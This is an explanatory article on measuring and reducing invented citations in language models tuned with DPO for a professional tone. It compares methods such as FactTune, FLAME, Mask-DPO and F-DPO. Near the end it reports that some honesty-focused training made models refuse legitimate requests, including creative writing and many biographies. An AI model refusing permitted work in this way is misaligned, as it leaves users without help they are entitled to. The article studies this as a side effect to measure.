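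To include the effect of unfamiliar facts, researchers could run the whole test on two SFT models, one trained on facts the base model had already learned and the other on facts that were new to it. The invented numbers below show the share of answers that might contain a made-up source.

| Facts in the SFT answers | DPO prefers plain tone | DPO prefers professional tone |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 20% | 22% |
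| Unfamiliar | 35% | 50% |

Here the professional tone adds 2 points when the facts are familiar and 15 when they are not. Researchers would therefore conclude that tone hardly matters if they used only familiar facts, and that it matters a great deal if they used only unfamiliar ones. Their measurements would be correct in either case, but wouldn't show whether the tone or the training data was to blame in general.

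## How can invented sources be detected when the style scores well?

A company that tunes a model for a professional tone needs to know whether the tuned model invents more sources than before, though it may not need to know whether the tone or the training data is the cause. The scores that developers usually watch can all improve while accuracy falls, so someone has to look up the sources the model cites.

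### What win rates and margins leave out

A win rate is the share of comparisons in which a person or judge model prefers one model's answer to another's. A model that wins 70 of 100 comparisons has a win rate of 70% whether its answers cite real studies or invented ones. Because some judges favour answers with citations, inventing sources could raise the rate. Simple style scores, such as the share of replies that end in a question mark, also don't measure whether claims are true.

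Developers also watch the preference margin, which they can compute during training without generating new answers. It measures only the change from the reference model, so it can grow while the rejected answer is still the more likely one. Suppose the reference model gives an answer with a fake study a log-probability 15 nats higher than an honest answer, and a developer labels the honest answer as better. A margin of 10 nats lowers the loss, but the fake study is still ahead by 5 nats, or about 150 times as likely as the honest answer.

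According to *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), this failure arises when the reference model favours the rejected answer by at least the true difference in reward divided by beta.

The loss is also a poor way to compare runs with different betas, because it depends only on beta multiplied by the margin. A margin of 10 nats at a beta of 0.1 gives the same loss as a margin of 100 nats at 0.01. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, found runs with nearly identical loss curves that had moved very different distances from the reference model.

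### A higher margin with worse logic

In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) compared the margin with what models could do. He trained Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B with DPO at 13 values of beta between 0.0005 and 0.1. Each run in this sweep started from a fresh base model and lasted 200 steps. He then tested the models on 14 fixed problems, three of them in logic. The score for each problem compares the length-adjusted log probabilities of a correct and an incorrect answer, and is positive when the model favours the correct one.

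In Llama 2, runs with higher margins tended to have lower logic scores, with a correlation of −0.91 across the 13 runs. A developer who picked the run with the highest margin would probably have picked one of the worst at logic. But the correlation doesn't measure how much the logic score changed, and Pollanen describes Llama's logic as "frozen" across the sweep. Its score was −0.95 at a beta of 0.01, so the model was failing these problems anyway.

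Mistral's correlation was slightly positive, at 0.27. The table shows some of its runs.

| Beta | Preference margin | Logic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 1.4 | −0.40 |
| 0.008 | 7.3 | +0.16 |
| 0.009 | 5.0 | −0.06 |
| 0.010 | 5.3 | +0.04 |
| 0.012 | 4.5 | +0.15 |
| 0.100 | 8.3 | −0.38 |

The run with the highest margin had one of the lower logic scores here too. Only three of the 13 runs had a positive logic score, all with a beta close to 0.01. Pollanen compares this narrow band to a phase transition, but much of it could be noise. He repeated the run at a beta of 0.006 with five random seeds, which change details such as the order of the training data. Mistral's logic scores had a standard deviation of about 0.13, nearly as large as the best score in the table. The variance of Llama's scores was 27 times smaller on logic and over 2,000 times smaller on resisting false claims.

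Pollanen also reports lasting damage from training at a higher beta. Mistral averaged +0.29 on logic after 200 steps at a beta of 0.01, but −0.12 when 200 steps at 0.02 came first. But the second group trained for twice as many steps, and the comparison includes no model trained for 400 steps at 0.01, so the extra training could explain the drop.

Pollanen treats a higher beta as stronger pressure on the model, whereas the usual view is that a lower beta allows more change. Kruzhilov's analysis helps to reconcile the two. Beta also multiplies the size of each update, so a short run at a very low beta may barely move the model. In Kruzhilov's tests on Qwen3 4B, with the learning rate fixed, the model moved furthest from the reference model at a beta of 0.002, and less at both higher and lower values. Pollanen's training method rescales updates, which partly hides this effect. With or without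 that rescaling, beta alone doesn't show how much a model has changed.

*Capability Traps in DPO*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reports results very similar to those in Pollanen's preprint. Both papers tested three open models and found one whose logic fell sharply as its preference score rose. The ICML paper is probably a later version of the preprint, although this is unconfirmed, so the two should not count as independent evidence. The ICML summary describes lasting damage to mathematics and formatting, while the preprint describes lasting damage to logic and formatting. If they are the same work, the finding about logic may not have held up. Neither reports a count of invented sources.

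### DPO can also do well on factuality

Other evidence is more favourable to DPO. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) applied four kinds of preference tuning (DPO, PPO, ORPO and KTO) to the same SFT version of LLaMA 7B in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, a paper from an EACL student workshop. PPO is the reinforcement learning algorithm traditionally used in RLHF. ORPO adds a preference term to SFT and needs no reference model. KTO learns from single answers labelled good or bad rather than from pairs.

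The factuality and conciseness columns give the share of answers that the judge, Llama 3.1 70B, rated at least as good as a reference answer. Diversity combines three measures of how much 16 answers to the same prompt differ. AlpacaEval is a public set of instructions that the models had not trained on.

| Method | Factuality, AlpacaEval | Factuality, harder instructions | Conciseness, AlpacaEval | Diversity, AlpacaEval |
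|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 60.5% | 75.8% | 48.7% | 0.54 |
| PPO | 58.9% | 75.4% | 56.1% | 0.54 |
| DPO | 66.2% | 85.0% | 25.6% | 0.52 |
| ORPO | 62.1% | 81.1% | 44.1% | 0.56 |
| KTO | 66.9% | 85.8% | 31.9% | 0.50 |

DPO and KTO did best on factuality, which is evidence against the general claim that DPO makes models less accurate. Overall diversity hardly differed, though one of the three diversity measures dropped with every method except ORPO.

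DPO and KTO's lead in factuality may partly reflect length, because the definition of factuality includes completeness and these two methods gave the least concise answers. The factuality scores are also fairly noisy, since human annotators agreed with the judge on only 77.6% of factuality decisions.

The comparison with PPO is even less certain because the paper's detailed results are inconsistent. With less random sampling, one table lists PPO at 58.9% on AlpacaEval, while another implies 65.7%, which would put it level with KTO. This discrepancy does not affect the lead over SFT.

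A model could score well on this measure and still invent sources. The judge compared each answer with a reference answer and didn't look anything up, so a fake study that supported the right conclusion could easily pass.

### The same questions before and after tuning

A more direct test puts the same questions to the model before tuning, after SFT and after DPO.

1. Choose questions of two kinds. For some, a person has already found a real source. The others ask about a study that does not exist.
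2. Ask each question at every stage with a neutral prompt and again with a prompt that requests a professional answer. Use a new conversation each time, keep the settings the same and turn off web search. With 200 questions, this gives 1,200 answers. A base model may need a few example answers in its prompt before it will answer at all.
3. Shuffle the answers and hide the stage that each came from. Otherwise, a checker that becomes stricter partway through, as Naboulsi's judge model did, could create a difference between the stages.
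4. Record separately whether each cited source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether the model admits that it doesn't know.

Some of the questions with real sources should be about obscure works. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, asked models short questions about artworks and papers, some real but little-known and others made up for the test. The models were more likely to guess, rather than decline to answer, when the work was real but obscure than when it was made up. A test that used only nonexistent studies could therefore make a model look safer than it is.

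The three scores need to be separate because an answer can pass one and fail another. Here are some invented answers to the question about cooking pasta in the mountains.

| Answer | Source exists? | Supports the claim? | Admits ignorance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites Keller and Moser for a 38% increase | No | No | No |
| Cites a real physics textbook for a 38% increase, which is not in the book | Yes | No | No |
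| Cites the same textbook for the lower boiling point, which is in the book | Yes | Yes | No |
| "I don't know of a study that measured this." | None cited | None cited | Yes |
| "I'm not sure, but Keller and Moser found 38%." | No | No | Yes |

A model can avoid inventing sources by declining every question, so the results should also include how often it cites a suitable real source when one exists.

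Comparing the stages helps locate a problem. If the invention rate rises after SFT and then stays level, changing the preference pairs is unlikely to help much. If the rate rises after DPO even with the neutral prompt, users can trigger the increase without asking for a professional tone. The test still can't separate the effect of tone from the effects of other differences between the chosen and rejected answers.

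### Does the source exist?

Checking 1,200 answers by hand is slow, but a program can do much of the first stage. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, describe one that splits each reference into its title, authors, year and venue (the journal or conference). It looks up the reference's digital identifier, if there is one, and searches two large databases, Crossref and Semantic Scholar, for the title. It then scores each possible match:

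score = 0.60 × title + 0.20 × authors + 0.15 × year + 0.05 × venue

Each part of the score ranges from 0 to 1. The program labels a reference "existing" if its best match scores at least 0.85, "fabricated" if it scores below 0.60, and "unresolved" in between. A reference with a perfect title, the wrong authors and venue, and a year off by one scores 0.60 + 0.075, or 0.675, so it is unresolved.

The researchers checked 100 of these labels by hand. Of the 32 references labelled as existing, 31 did exist, and 29 of the 33 labelled as fabricated were fake. The 35 references in the middle group were much less clear: 16 were fabricated, 4 were real and 15 remained unresolved even after the check. A developer should report this group separately and have a person check at least a sample of it.

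Zhao and colleagues also show that checking only the format and dates of references can miss nearly all of the problem. They asked four models 144 questions, without web search, and requested references from a set range of recent years. At most 2.7% of each model's references fell outside the range. But with this date restriction, the share that the program could confirm as existing fell from 38.1% to 11.9% for Claude Sonnet and from 23.5% to 1.9% for GPT-4o. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B started below 10% and fell to just over 1%.

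The checker needs testing on references already known to be valid or invalid. *GhostCite* (2026) tested language models as checkers on 50 valid and 50 invalid references, one at a time. *CiteAudit* (2026) offers an open benchmark for such tests. It combines citation errors found in real papers with fakes that its researchers made by altering references.

### Does the source support the claim?

A model can cite a real paper for a claim that isn't in it. Detecting this requires claim-level checking, which means breaking an answer into separate factual claims and comparing each one with its source.

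*HalluHard* is probably the most suitable recent benchmark for detecting invented sources, because it scores separately whether a source exists and whether it supports the claim. It contains 950 starting questions about law, research, medical guidelines and programming. Another model generates two follow-up questions in the role of the user, and every prompt includes a request for citations.

For tasks other than programming, a language model first extracts the cited claims. The system then searches the web for each source, downloads the full text where it can, including PDFs, and selects the most relevant passages. A judge model decides whether the source exists and whether it supports the claim. An older method, SAFE, uses only search-result snippets, so it can miss evidence deep inside a paper.

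Fan and colleagues compared the judge with two people on more than 120 claims from ten answers. The judge matched the two people's consensus on 97.0% of decisions about whether a source existed and 87.9% of decisions about whether it supported the claim. The two people agreed with each other on 92.5% of the decisions about support, so some of these are hard even for a careful reader.

The table shows the share of claims that failed each check on the research questions. The models date from late 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones.

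| Model | Source failed | Support failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Web search fixed most of the missing sources but left many claims unsupported. About half of GPT-5.2's claims lacked support even with web search, but a developer who checked only whether sources exist would conclude that the model was correct about 94% of the time.

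The benchmark has two limits for a company testing a professional tone. All its prompts ask for citations, so it can't show whether tuning makes a model cite more often without being asked. It also extracts only claims that have a reference, so it would miss invented credentials, which need a separate check.

### How many answers are enough?

Suppose 20 of 200 answers contain an invented source before tuning and 36 of 200 do afterwards. The rate has risen from 10% to 18%, or by 8 percentage points. If the two sets of answers are independent, with different questions in each, the standard error of the difference is

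√(0.10 × 0.90 / 200 + 0.18 × 0.82 / 200) = 0.0345

An approximate 95% interval for the 8-point increase is 1.96 standard errors on either side, or about 1 to 15 points. Tuning probably did increase invention, but the data are consistent with both a trivial increase and one large enough to stop a product launch. If the true rates were 10% and 18%, a test of this size would still miss the increase at the usual 5% significance level more than a third of the time.

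Asking the same 200 questions both times usually gives a more precise result. Some questions tempt almost any model to invent a source and others tempt almost none, and pairing removes much of this variation. Let a be the number of questions on which only the tuned model invents a source, and b the number on which only the untuned model does. With n questions, the standard error becomes

√(a + b − (a − b)² / n) / n

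Every row below has the same totals, 20 and 36, but the interval depends on how much the two sets of questions overlap.

| Invented both times | Only before tuning | Only after tuning | Rise, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 16 | 4 to 12 points |
| 16 | 4 | 20 | 3 to 13 points |
| 4 | 16 | 32 | 1 to 15 points |

In the last row, the overlap is about what chance would produce, so pairing gains almost nothing. Developers should keep the result for each question, because the two totals alone are not enough to calculate the paired interval.

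Several citations in one answer are not independent evidence, since a model that invents one is likely to invent another. Zhao and colleagues accounted for this by resampling whole questions to calculate their confidence intervals. Citations are not independent across follow-up questions either. In *HalluHard*, between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from a model's first answer reappeared later in the conversation.

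Mistakes by the checker can hide part of a real rise in invented sources. If the checker misses a fifth of the answers with invented sources and wrongly flags 5% of the others, true rates of 10% and 18% appear as 12.5% and 18.5%, a rise of 6 points instead of 8.

These intervals also describe only one tuned model. Mistral's results in Pollanen's experiments varied considerably when only the random seed changed, so a model from another run on the same preference pairs might invent more or fewer sources. A company that wants to judge its training data, and not just one model, should tune several copies with different seeds and ask them all the same questions.

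## Which changes to training keep the tone and reduce invention?

If a tuned model invents more sources than before, its developer can change the preference pairs, the DPO loss or the SFT data. Experiments on open models show that each change can reduce false claims. Researchers counted false claims of any kind, often in biographies, but did not count invented sources. Few measured tone, although a model can also make fewer false claims by saying less, refusing more often or losing its professional voice.

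### Ranking answers by truthfulness

FactTune keeps the DPO loss and changes how the pairs are ranked. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) had a 7-billion-parameter Llama model write ten short biographies of each of 296 people. A program split each biography into separate claims and scored it by the share that Wikipedia supported. In each pair of biographies of the same person, the higher-scoring one became the chosen answer. Ten biographies make 45 pairs, so this produces up to 13,320 pairs without human labeling, which takes a professional fact-checker about nine minutes per biography.

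After SFT, Llama 2 7B averaged 5.2 false claims per biography of a new person. After DPO on the ranked pairs, it averaged 2.0, and correct claims rose from 12.2 to 17.1. On medical questions, false claims fell from 6.8 to 3.5 per answer. The program that ranked the training answers also scored these results. However, people who checked biographies from Llama 1 found a similar improvement, with accuracy rising from 58% to 85%.

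A second version of the method needs no reference text. It turns each claim into a question, has a model answer the question 20 times, and uses the share of answers that agree as the score. An invented study would probably get a low score, because a model with nothing to recall should name different researchers each time. The exception is if mode collapse makes it repeat the same names. This version cut false claims in biographies about as much as the first did, but correct claims also fell slightly, from 12.2 to 11.3.

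Tian and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare the tone of answers from the tuned and SFT models. It rated the tuned model's answers as less conversational in 31 of 40 comparisons for Llama 1 and 21 of 32 for Llama 2, though the second result could be chance. Sentences became simpler and more direct, and some biographies no longer followed chronological order. A company that wants a professional voice might welcome some of these changes. But the pairs were ranked only by truthfulness, so the method does not preserve the model's original tone.

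### When more accurate examples make a model less accurate

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to improve the chosen answers by looking up facts before writing the answers. Their pilot study with Llama 2 7B used retrieval, in which a program finds relevant text and adds it to the model's prompt. The table gives average results for biographies of 183 people.

| Training | Accuracy | Correct claims | False claims |
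|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.1% | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| None, but with retrieval when answering | 55.4% | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| SFT on the model's own answers | 37.9% | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT on answers written with retrieval | 35.7% | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO on the model's own answers, ranked by accuracy | 41.6% | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO preferring answers written with retrieval to the model's own | 23.5% | 12.7 | 34.9 |

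Retrieval made the biographies much more accurate, but training the model to prefer those biographies made it much less accurate when it wrote without retrieval. Lin and colleagues think this is because the retrieved text contained facts that the model had not learned.

The full method, FLAME, therefore trains a model on its own answers to prompts that need facts. The model first separates these prompts, such as a request for a brief history of coffee, from the others, such as a request for a story about a pig that goes to the moon. In SFT, it learns from its own answers to the factual prompts and from human answers to the rest. In DPO, it learns from pairs of answers ranked by helpfulness and, for factual prompts, from extra pairs ranked by accuracy.

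Llama 2 70B made 35.0 false claims per biography after ordinary SFT and DPO, and 28.5 after FLAME. Correct claims rose from 24.6 to 25.9. In comparisons scored by a judge model, the FLAME model's answers won against the ordinary model's 51.2% of the time, so the two were about equally helpful. When Lin and colleagues instead applied DPO to the ordinary SFT model using only the accuracy pairs, false claims fell further, to 23.9, but the win rate dropped to 40.8%. The extra work in FLAME is mainly generating several answers to each prompt and checking the factual ones.

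FLAME's tests did not score tone separately, but the method discards any accuracy pair whose two answers differ by more than half a point in helpfulness on a scale of 1 to 5. This probably keeps some differences in manner out of these pairs. A developer could apply the same rule to a tone score, so that the accuracy pairs would not also teach the model to sound less professional.

### Ignoring the false sentences

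The more accurate of two answers can still contain false sentences, and ordinary DPO rewards those along with the rest. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, solve this by leaving some sentences out of the loss. A separate model, ANAH-v2, first labels every sentence as true or false, and the answer with the larger share of true sentences becomes the chosen one. The preference margin is then

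m = (sum over true sentences in y⁺ of log π(s) − log π₀(s)) − (sum over false sentences in y⁻ of log π(s) − log π₀(s))

where π(s) is the probability of sentence s given the prompt and the sentences before it. The false sentences in the chosen answer and the true sentences in the rejected one have no direct effect.

In the pasta example, the answer that admits to knowing no study becomes the chosen answer because all its sentences are true. The rejected answer begins with a true sentence, "Cooking times increase with altitude", followed by the false one about Keller and Moser. Ordinary DPO would lower the probability of both sentences, whereas Mask-DPO lowers only that of the false one. This could help preserve a professional tone, although the method would still reward the chosen answer's casual wording.

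Gu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 8,000 questions and tested it on 177 questions about other topics. As measured with ANAH-v2, the share of true sentences was 49.2% before training, 68.4% after ordinary DPO and 77.5% with the masks. ANAH-v2 was also used to choose the training pairs, so its scores may overstate the method's benefit. Accuracy measured with FactScore, a separate checker, was 19.4%, 23.4% and 25.6%. The masks therefore improved on ordinary DPO by about 2 points with FactScore, compared with 9 with ANAH-v2.

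The model also made 43% fewer claims in biographies, which were not part of its training. False claims fell from 31.6 to 15.2 per answer, but correct claims also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2. The main results include no measure of tone. Answers with so many fewer claims may well sound different, though they might still sound professional.

Masks did not solve the problem with looked-up facts. In another test, the same model wrote both answers in each pair, with a relevant document in its prompt for the chosen answer and without it for the rejected one. Training on these pairs reduced accuracy to 39.4%, well below the level before training. The tuned model wrote more than twice as many sentences as the original, and most of them were false. Gu and colleagues suggest that the difference between the two prompts caused the harm, whereas Lin and colleagues attribute it to unfamiliar facts. In both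 experiments, the model had learned to write as if it still had a document in its prompt.

### F-DPO

*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) describes F-DPO, which corrects preference labels that favour a false answer and gives more weight to differences in accuracy. To build the training data, the researchers took about 80,000 public preference pairs and had GPT-4o mini label each answer as factual or hallucinated. They also had a language model add two or three subtle errors to correct answers while keeping them fluent and confident.

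The first change, label flipping, swaps the chosen and rejected answers when the chosen one is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual. Of the 45,000 pairs in the final dataset, 20,000 have a factual chosen answer and a hallucinated rejected one, 15,000 have two factual answers, and 10,000 have two hallucinated answers.

The second change is a factuality margin, which alters the DPO loss for the 20,000 pairs that differ in accuracy. For these pairs, the loss is

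loss = −log σ(β × (m − λ))

where m is the usual preference margin and λ, which Chaduvula and colleagues set to 100, is a fixed penalty. For all other pairs, the loss is the same as in ordinary DPO.

The paper does not state beta. If beta is 0.1 and the penalty λ is 100, then at the start of training, when m is zero, σ(β × (m − λ)) is σ(−10), or about 0.00005, and the loss is 10 instead of 0.693. The table shows the effect on DPO's weighting term.

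| Preference margin, in nats | Weight in ordinary DPO | Weight with a penalty of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.99995 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.9999 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| 100 | 0.00005 | 0.5 |

F-DPO keeps updating the model at almost full strength until the margin nears 100 nats, so the penalty in effect switches off the weighting for these pairs. This depends on beta, because the weight would start at only 0.73 if beta were 0.01. The formula could also explain why Chaduvula and colleagues found similar results for penalties from 50 to 100. With beta at 0.1, the weight starts above 0.99 at both ends of that range, so a larger penalty hardly changes the training.

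The table below shows the hallucination rate for each of the seven models. GPT-4o mini scored each answer's factuality from 0 to 10, and answers below 5 counted as hallucinated.

| Model | Before | Ordinary DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
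| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

Ordinary DPO raised the hallucination rate in five models and lowered it in two. F-DPO gave a lower rate than ordinary DPO in all seven, but it left Gemma 2 2B above its starting rate. This contradicts the claim in Chaduvula and colleagues' abstract that F-DPO consistently reduced hallucination compared with the original models. The rates are all multiples of 0.2%, which suggests a test of 500 answers. If so, Gemma 2 2B's increase is only nine answers and could be due to chance, as could the smaller increases after ordinary DPO.

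Both changes seem to help. In Qwen2.5 14B, flipping the labels without the penalty reduced the rate from 8.0% to 3.6%, the penalty without flipping reduced it to 3.2%, and the two together reduced it to 0.8%. The penalty may work without flipping because pairs with the wrong label then have almost no effect on training. For such a pair, the paper's definition reverses the sign of the penalty, so the effective margin starts at 100 and the weight is almost zero.

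The results may overstate the improvement, because GPT-4o mini both labelled the training data and judged the answers. A model trained this way may partly learn what GPT-4o mini labels as true. Chaduvula and colleagues report a correlation of 0.8 between its scores and human ratings on a sample of answers, which is reassuring but does not rule this out. GPT-4o mini also could not look up studies when judging the answers.

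It is also unclear how well the judge separated factuality from other qualities. In the paper's two sample comparisons, the ordinary DPO model helps with requests to break encryption and to hide a divorce from lawyers. The judge gives both answers 1 out of 10 for factuality, largely because they encourage illegal or unethical behaviour. It gives the F-DPO model's refusal to help break encryption a 9. Some of the drop in hallucination could therefore come from safer behaviour instead of more accurate claims.

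Gains were much smaller on AlpacaEval, which the models had not trained on. Qwen3 8B, which improved most in the main test, rose from 1.7% before training to 3.0% after F-DPO. Two other models ended very slightly above their starting rates. On TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5 14B chose the correct answer 58.5% of the time after F-DPO, compared with 50.0% before training and 47.2% after ordinary DPO.

Chaduvula and colleagues measured helpfulness, which rose in all seven models on their main test, but they did not measure tone. Label flipping could easily damage a tone that a company wants. If the professional answer in a pair contains a fake study and the casual one doesn't, swapping their labels rewards the casual voice, and the penalty strengthens that effect. The pairs with deliberately added errors carry less of this risk because both answers should sound equally fluent and confident. But the paper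 does not report what happens when a model trains on those pairs alone.

The method takes little compute because it needs only one label per answer and no extra model during training. The labelling prompt would need some care, however, because under it GPT-4o mini is meant to mark vague, incomplete or unverifiable answers as hallucinated. It could therefore also mark an honest statement that the model knows of no study.

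### Removing facts the model does not know

Much of the rise in fabricated citations in Naboulsi's study came with SFT, so changing only the preference pairs may leave most of the problem in place. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested "knowledge-aligned SFT", which limits the example answers to facts the base model learned in pretraining.

They propose two ways to do this. In Evidence Rewrite, the base model writes an answer, a program checks its claims against Wikipedia, and another model writes a new answer from the supported claims. Recall Rewrite starts from the original human answer and tests whether the base model can recall each of its factual claims:

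1. A language model writes five different questions about the claim.
2. The base model answers each question twice.
3. The claim counts as known if at least two questions get an answer that supports it and no more than two get an answer that contradicts it.
4. A language model removes the unknown claims and rewrites the answer in the same style. If too little remains, it writes a refusal.

Becker and colleagues applied both methods to 3,468 examples and trained Qwen3 4B on the results. They also tested the SFT half of FLAME and an older method, UNITcut, which removes claims to which the base model assigns low probability. The table shows the share of claims that a fact-checking program could support and gives more detail on the 500 biographies. WildHalu covers a wider range of subjects, such as finance and computing.

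| SFT data | Supported, WildHalu | Supported, biographies | Supported claims in all biographies | Biographies refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 76.6% | 36.0% | 5,061 | 4 |
| FLAME | 73.0% | 34.0% | 5,066 | 6 |
| UNITcut | 81.2% | 45.1% | 5,043 | 3 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 80.1% | 42.3% | 3,663 | 6 |
| Recall Rewrite | 84.2% | 56.2% | 2,561 | 252 |

Recall Rewrite produced the most reliable answers, but the model refused to write half of the biographies, mostly those of people for whom the ordinary model made things up. Unsupported claims fell from an estimated 9,000 to 2,000, while supported ones fell by half. UNITcut may be the better compromise for an assistant that has to answer most questions, because it removed about a third of the unsupported claims and almost none of the supported ones.

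FLAME did not help in this test, but the test is a limited check on the original result because it used a much smaller model than Llama 2 70B and left out FLAME's DPO stage. Training a model on its own answers may also reinforce any false claims in them.

A further experiment gives better evidence that unknown facts in the training data are a cause of invention. Becker and colleagues built three training sets with the same prompts, each with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals, and varied the share of factual claims that were known. When all the claims were known, 51.8% of the claims in the model's biographies were supported. When half or none were known, about 39% were. The model refused to write 214 biographies when all the training claims were known, 13 when half were, and 4 when none were. Examples of refusal may therefore do little if the other examples still teach the model to state unknown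 facts. The experiment used one model and one dataset, and the answers with no known claims were also shorter.

The method takes a lot of computation because it generates ten answers from the base model for each claim and checks every one. Becker and colleagues consider it more useful for diagnosis than for preparing large datasets. They told the rewriting model to preserve the original style but did not include a score for tone in their main results.

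Using less SFT data is a cheaper option. Ye, Yang and colleagues tested five Llama models on factual questions without reference material (*Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge from Token and Parameter Levels*). Models trained on 1,920 examples did up to 14% worse than models trained on 240. A developer who only wants to change a model's voice could reasonably start with a few hundred examples and test the result before adding more.

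### Rewriting a flawed pair

The two answers in the pasta pair differ in both tone and honesty. Swapping the labels would reverse both preferences, so it is better to replace the pair with two new pairs.

| Pair | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "Cooking times increase with altitude. Keller and Moser's controlled trial of 2011 recorded a 38% increase for penne at 2,500 metres." | "Yes, a bit longer, because water boils at a lower temperature up there. I don't know of a study that measured how much." |
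| Tone only | "Cooking times increase with altitude because water boils at a lower temperature. I know of no study that measured the effect." | "Yes, a bit longer, because water boils at a lower temperature up there. I don't know of a study that measured how much." |
| Source only | "Cooking times increase with altitude because water boils at a lower temperature. I know of no study that measured the effect." | "Cooking times increase with altitude because water boils at a lower temperature. Keller and Moser's controlled trial of 2011 recorded a 38% increase for penne at 2,500 metres." |

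In the tone-only pair, both answers make the same claims and admit the same gap in knowledge, so training should mainly affect the wording. In the source-only pair, the first sentences are identical, so DPO acts only on what follows. Both answers sound professional, and the model learns to prefer the one that admits ignorance to the one that cites a fake study.

Using only pairs like these could teach the model to deny knowing any study, so the data also needs questions for which the model does know one. For example, a user might ask whether anyone has tested how far people will go in obeying orders to hurt someone. The chosen answer could say that in Stanley Milgram's 1963 study, 26 of 40 participants gave what they believed was the strongest electric shock. The rejected answer would say, just as professionally, that the model knows of no such study. Before adding the pair, developers can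 use Recall Rewrite's questions to check that the model can recall Milgram's study.

No published experiment seems to have trained a model on this combination of pairs, but some evidence supports parts of it. Preference tuning can teach a model to decline. When Becker and colleagues tested the public copies of Olmo 3 7B, the SFT version refused to write 9 of the 500 biographies and the DPO version refused 200, while the share of supported claims in the remaining biographies rose from 30.7% to 45.7%. The comparison wasn't designed to isolate refusals, and the two versions also differ in everything else that DPO taught.

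Training a model to admit ignorance can also make it refuse requests it should answer. Recall Rewrite raised the share of unanswerable questions that the model refused from 50.7% to 79.1% on one test, but more of its refusals were mistakes. The model also refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, mostly requests for creative writing. *Don't Make It Up* reports that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's ability to express ignorance and proposes a method, SEAT, to preserve that ability while the model learns new facts. Developers should therefore repeat the test for unanswerable questions after every stage of training, including any later tuning for tone.

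In Gu and colleagues' experiments, accuracy rose to 77.5% when the model trained on pairs it had written itself, compared with 59.4% when it trained on pairs from another model. Covering more topics helped more than asking more questions about each one. With the same amount of data, one question on each of 2,682 topics gave 69.0% accuracy, while three questions on each of 894 topics gave 65.0%. A company with a few hundred pairs should probably spread them across many topics instead of writing many versions of the same question.

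Source-only pairs risk likelihood displacement because their answers are so alike. Using several rejected answers with different fake studies could help the model learn the general pattern, though this is untested.

### Looking up sources when answering

Retrieval reduces the need to recall sources from memory. In Lin and colleagues' pilot, it raised accuracy much more than any training run did. It leaves the tuned model's parameters unchanged, so it should preserve most of the professional tone. But the pilot did not measure tone, and text added to the prompt can influence how a model writes.

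The main drawback of retrieval is that it needs a search for each question, which slows answers and requires a good collection of documents. Retrieval also does not guarantee that a source supports the claim, as the *HalluHard* results showed, and it does not help when the search fails or someone turns it off.

A developer can train a model to use retrieved documents with pairs of answers to the same prompt, which includes a document. Both answers would have the same professional tone, but the chosen one would cite the document accurately and the rejected one would cite a study that is not in it. In some pairs, the prompt should contain no useful document, and the chosen answer should be an admission of ignorance. Becker and colleagues cite 2025 work, led by their co-author David Thulke, in which removing training examples that were unfaithful to the retrieved text made a model's answers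 more faithful. That result supports cleaning the examples, but the pairs described here were not tested.

### Checking that the tone survived

Researchers can show that any of these methods gives a company both the tone and the accuracy only if they measure both on the same answers. Tone is hard to measure because raters may treat citations as part of a professional manner. A model that stopped inventing studies could then get a lower score for tone even if the rest of its wording had not changed.

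A developer can compare the repaired model's answers twice with those of the model tuned only for tone. For the first comparison, the developer removes every sentence about sources, including admissions that no source is known, and asks raters which model sounds more professional. If the repaired model wins about half the time, it has kept its professional tone. In the second comparison, the raters see the full answers.

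If the repaired model does well in the first comparison and badly in the second, the raters were partly rewarding citations. Changing the preference pairs could not train the model to satisfy those raters honestly on questions where it has learned of no relevant study. The company would have to add retrieval or accept a professional answer that states no source is known.
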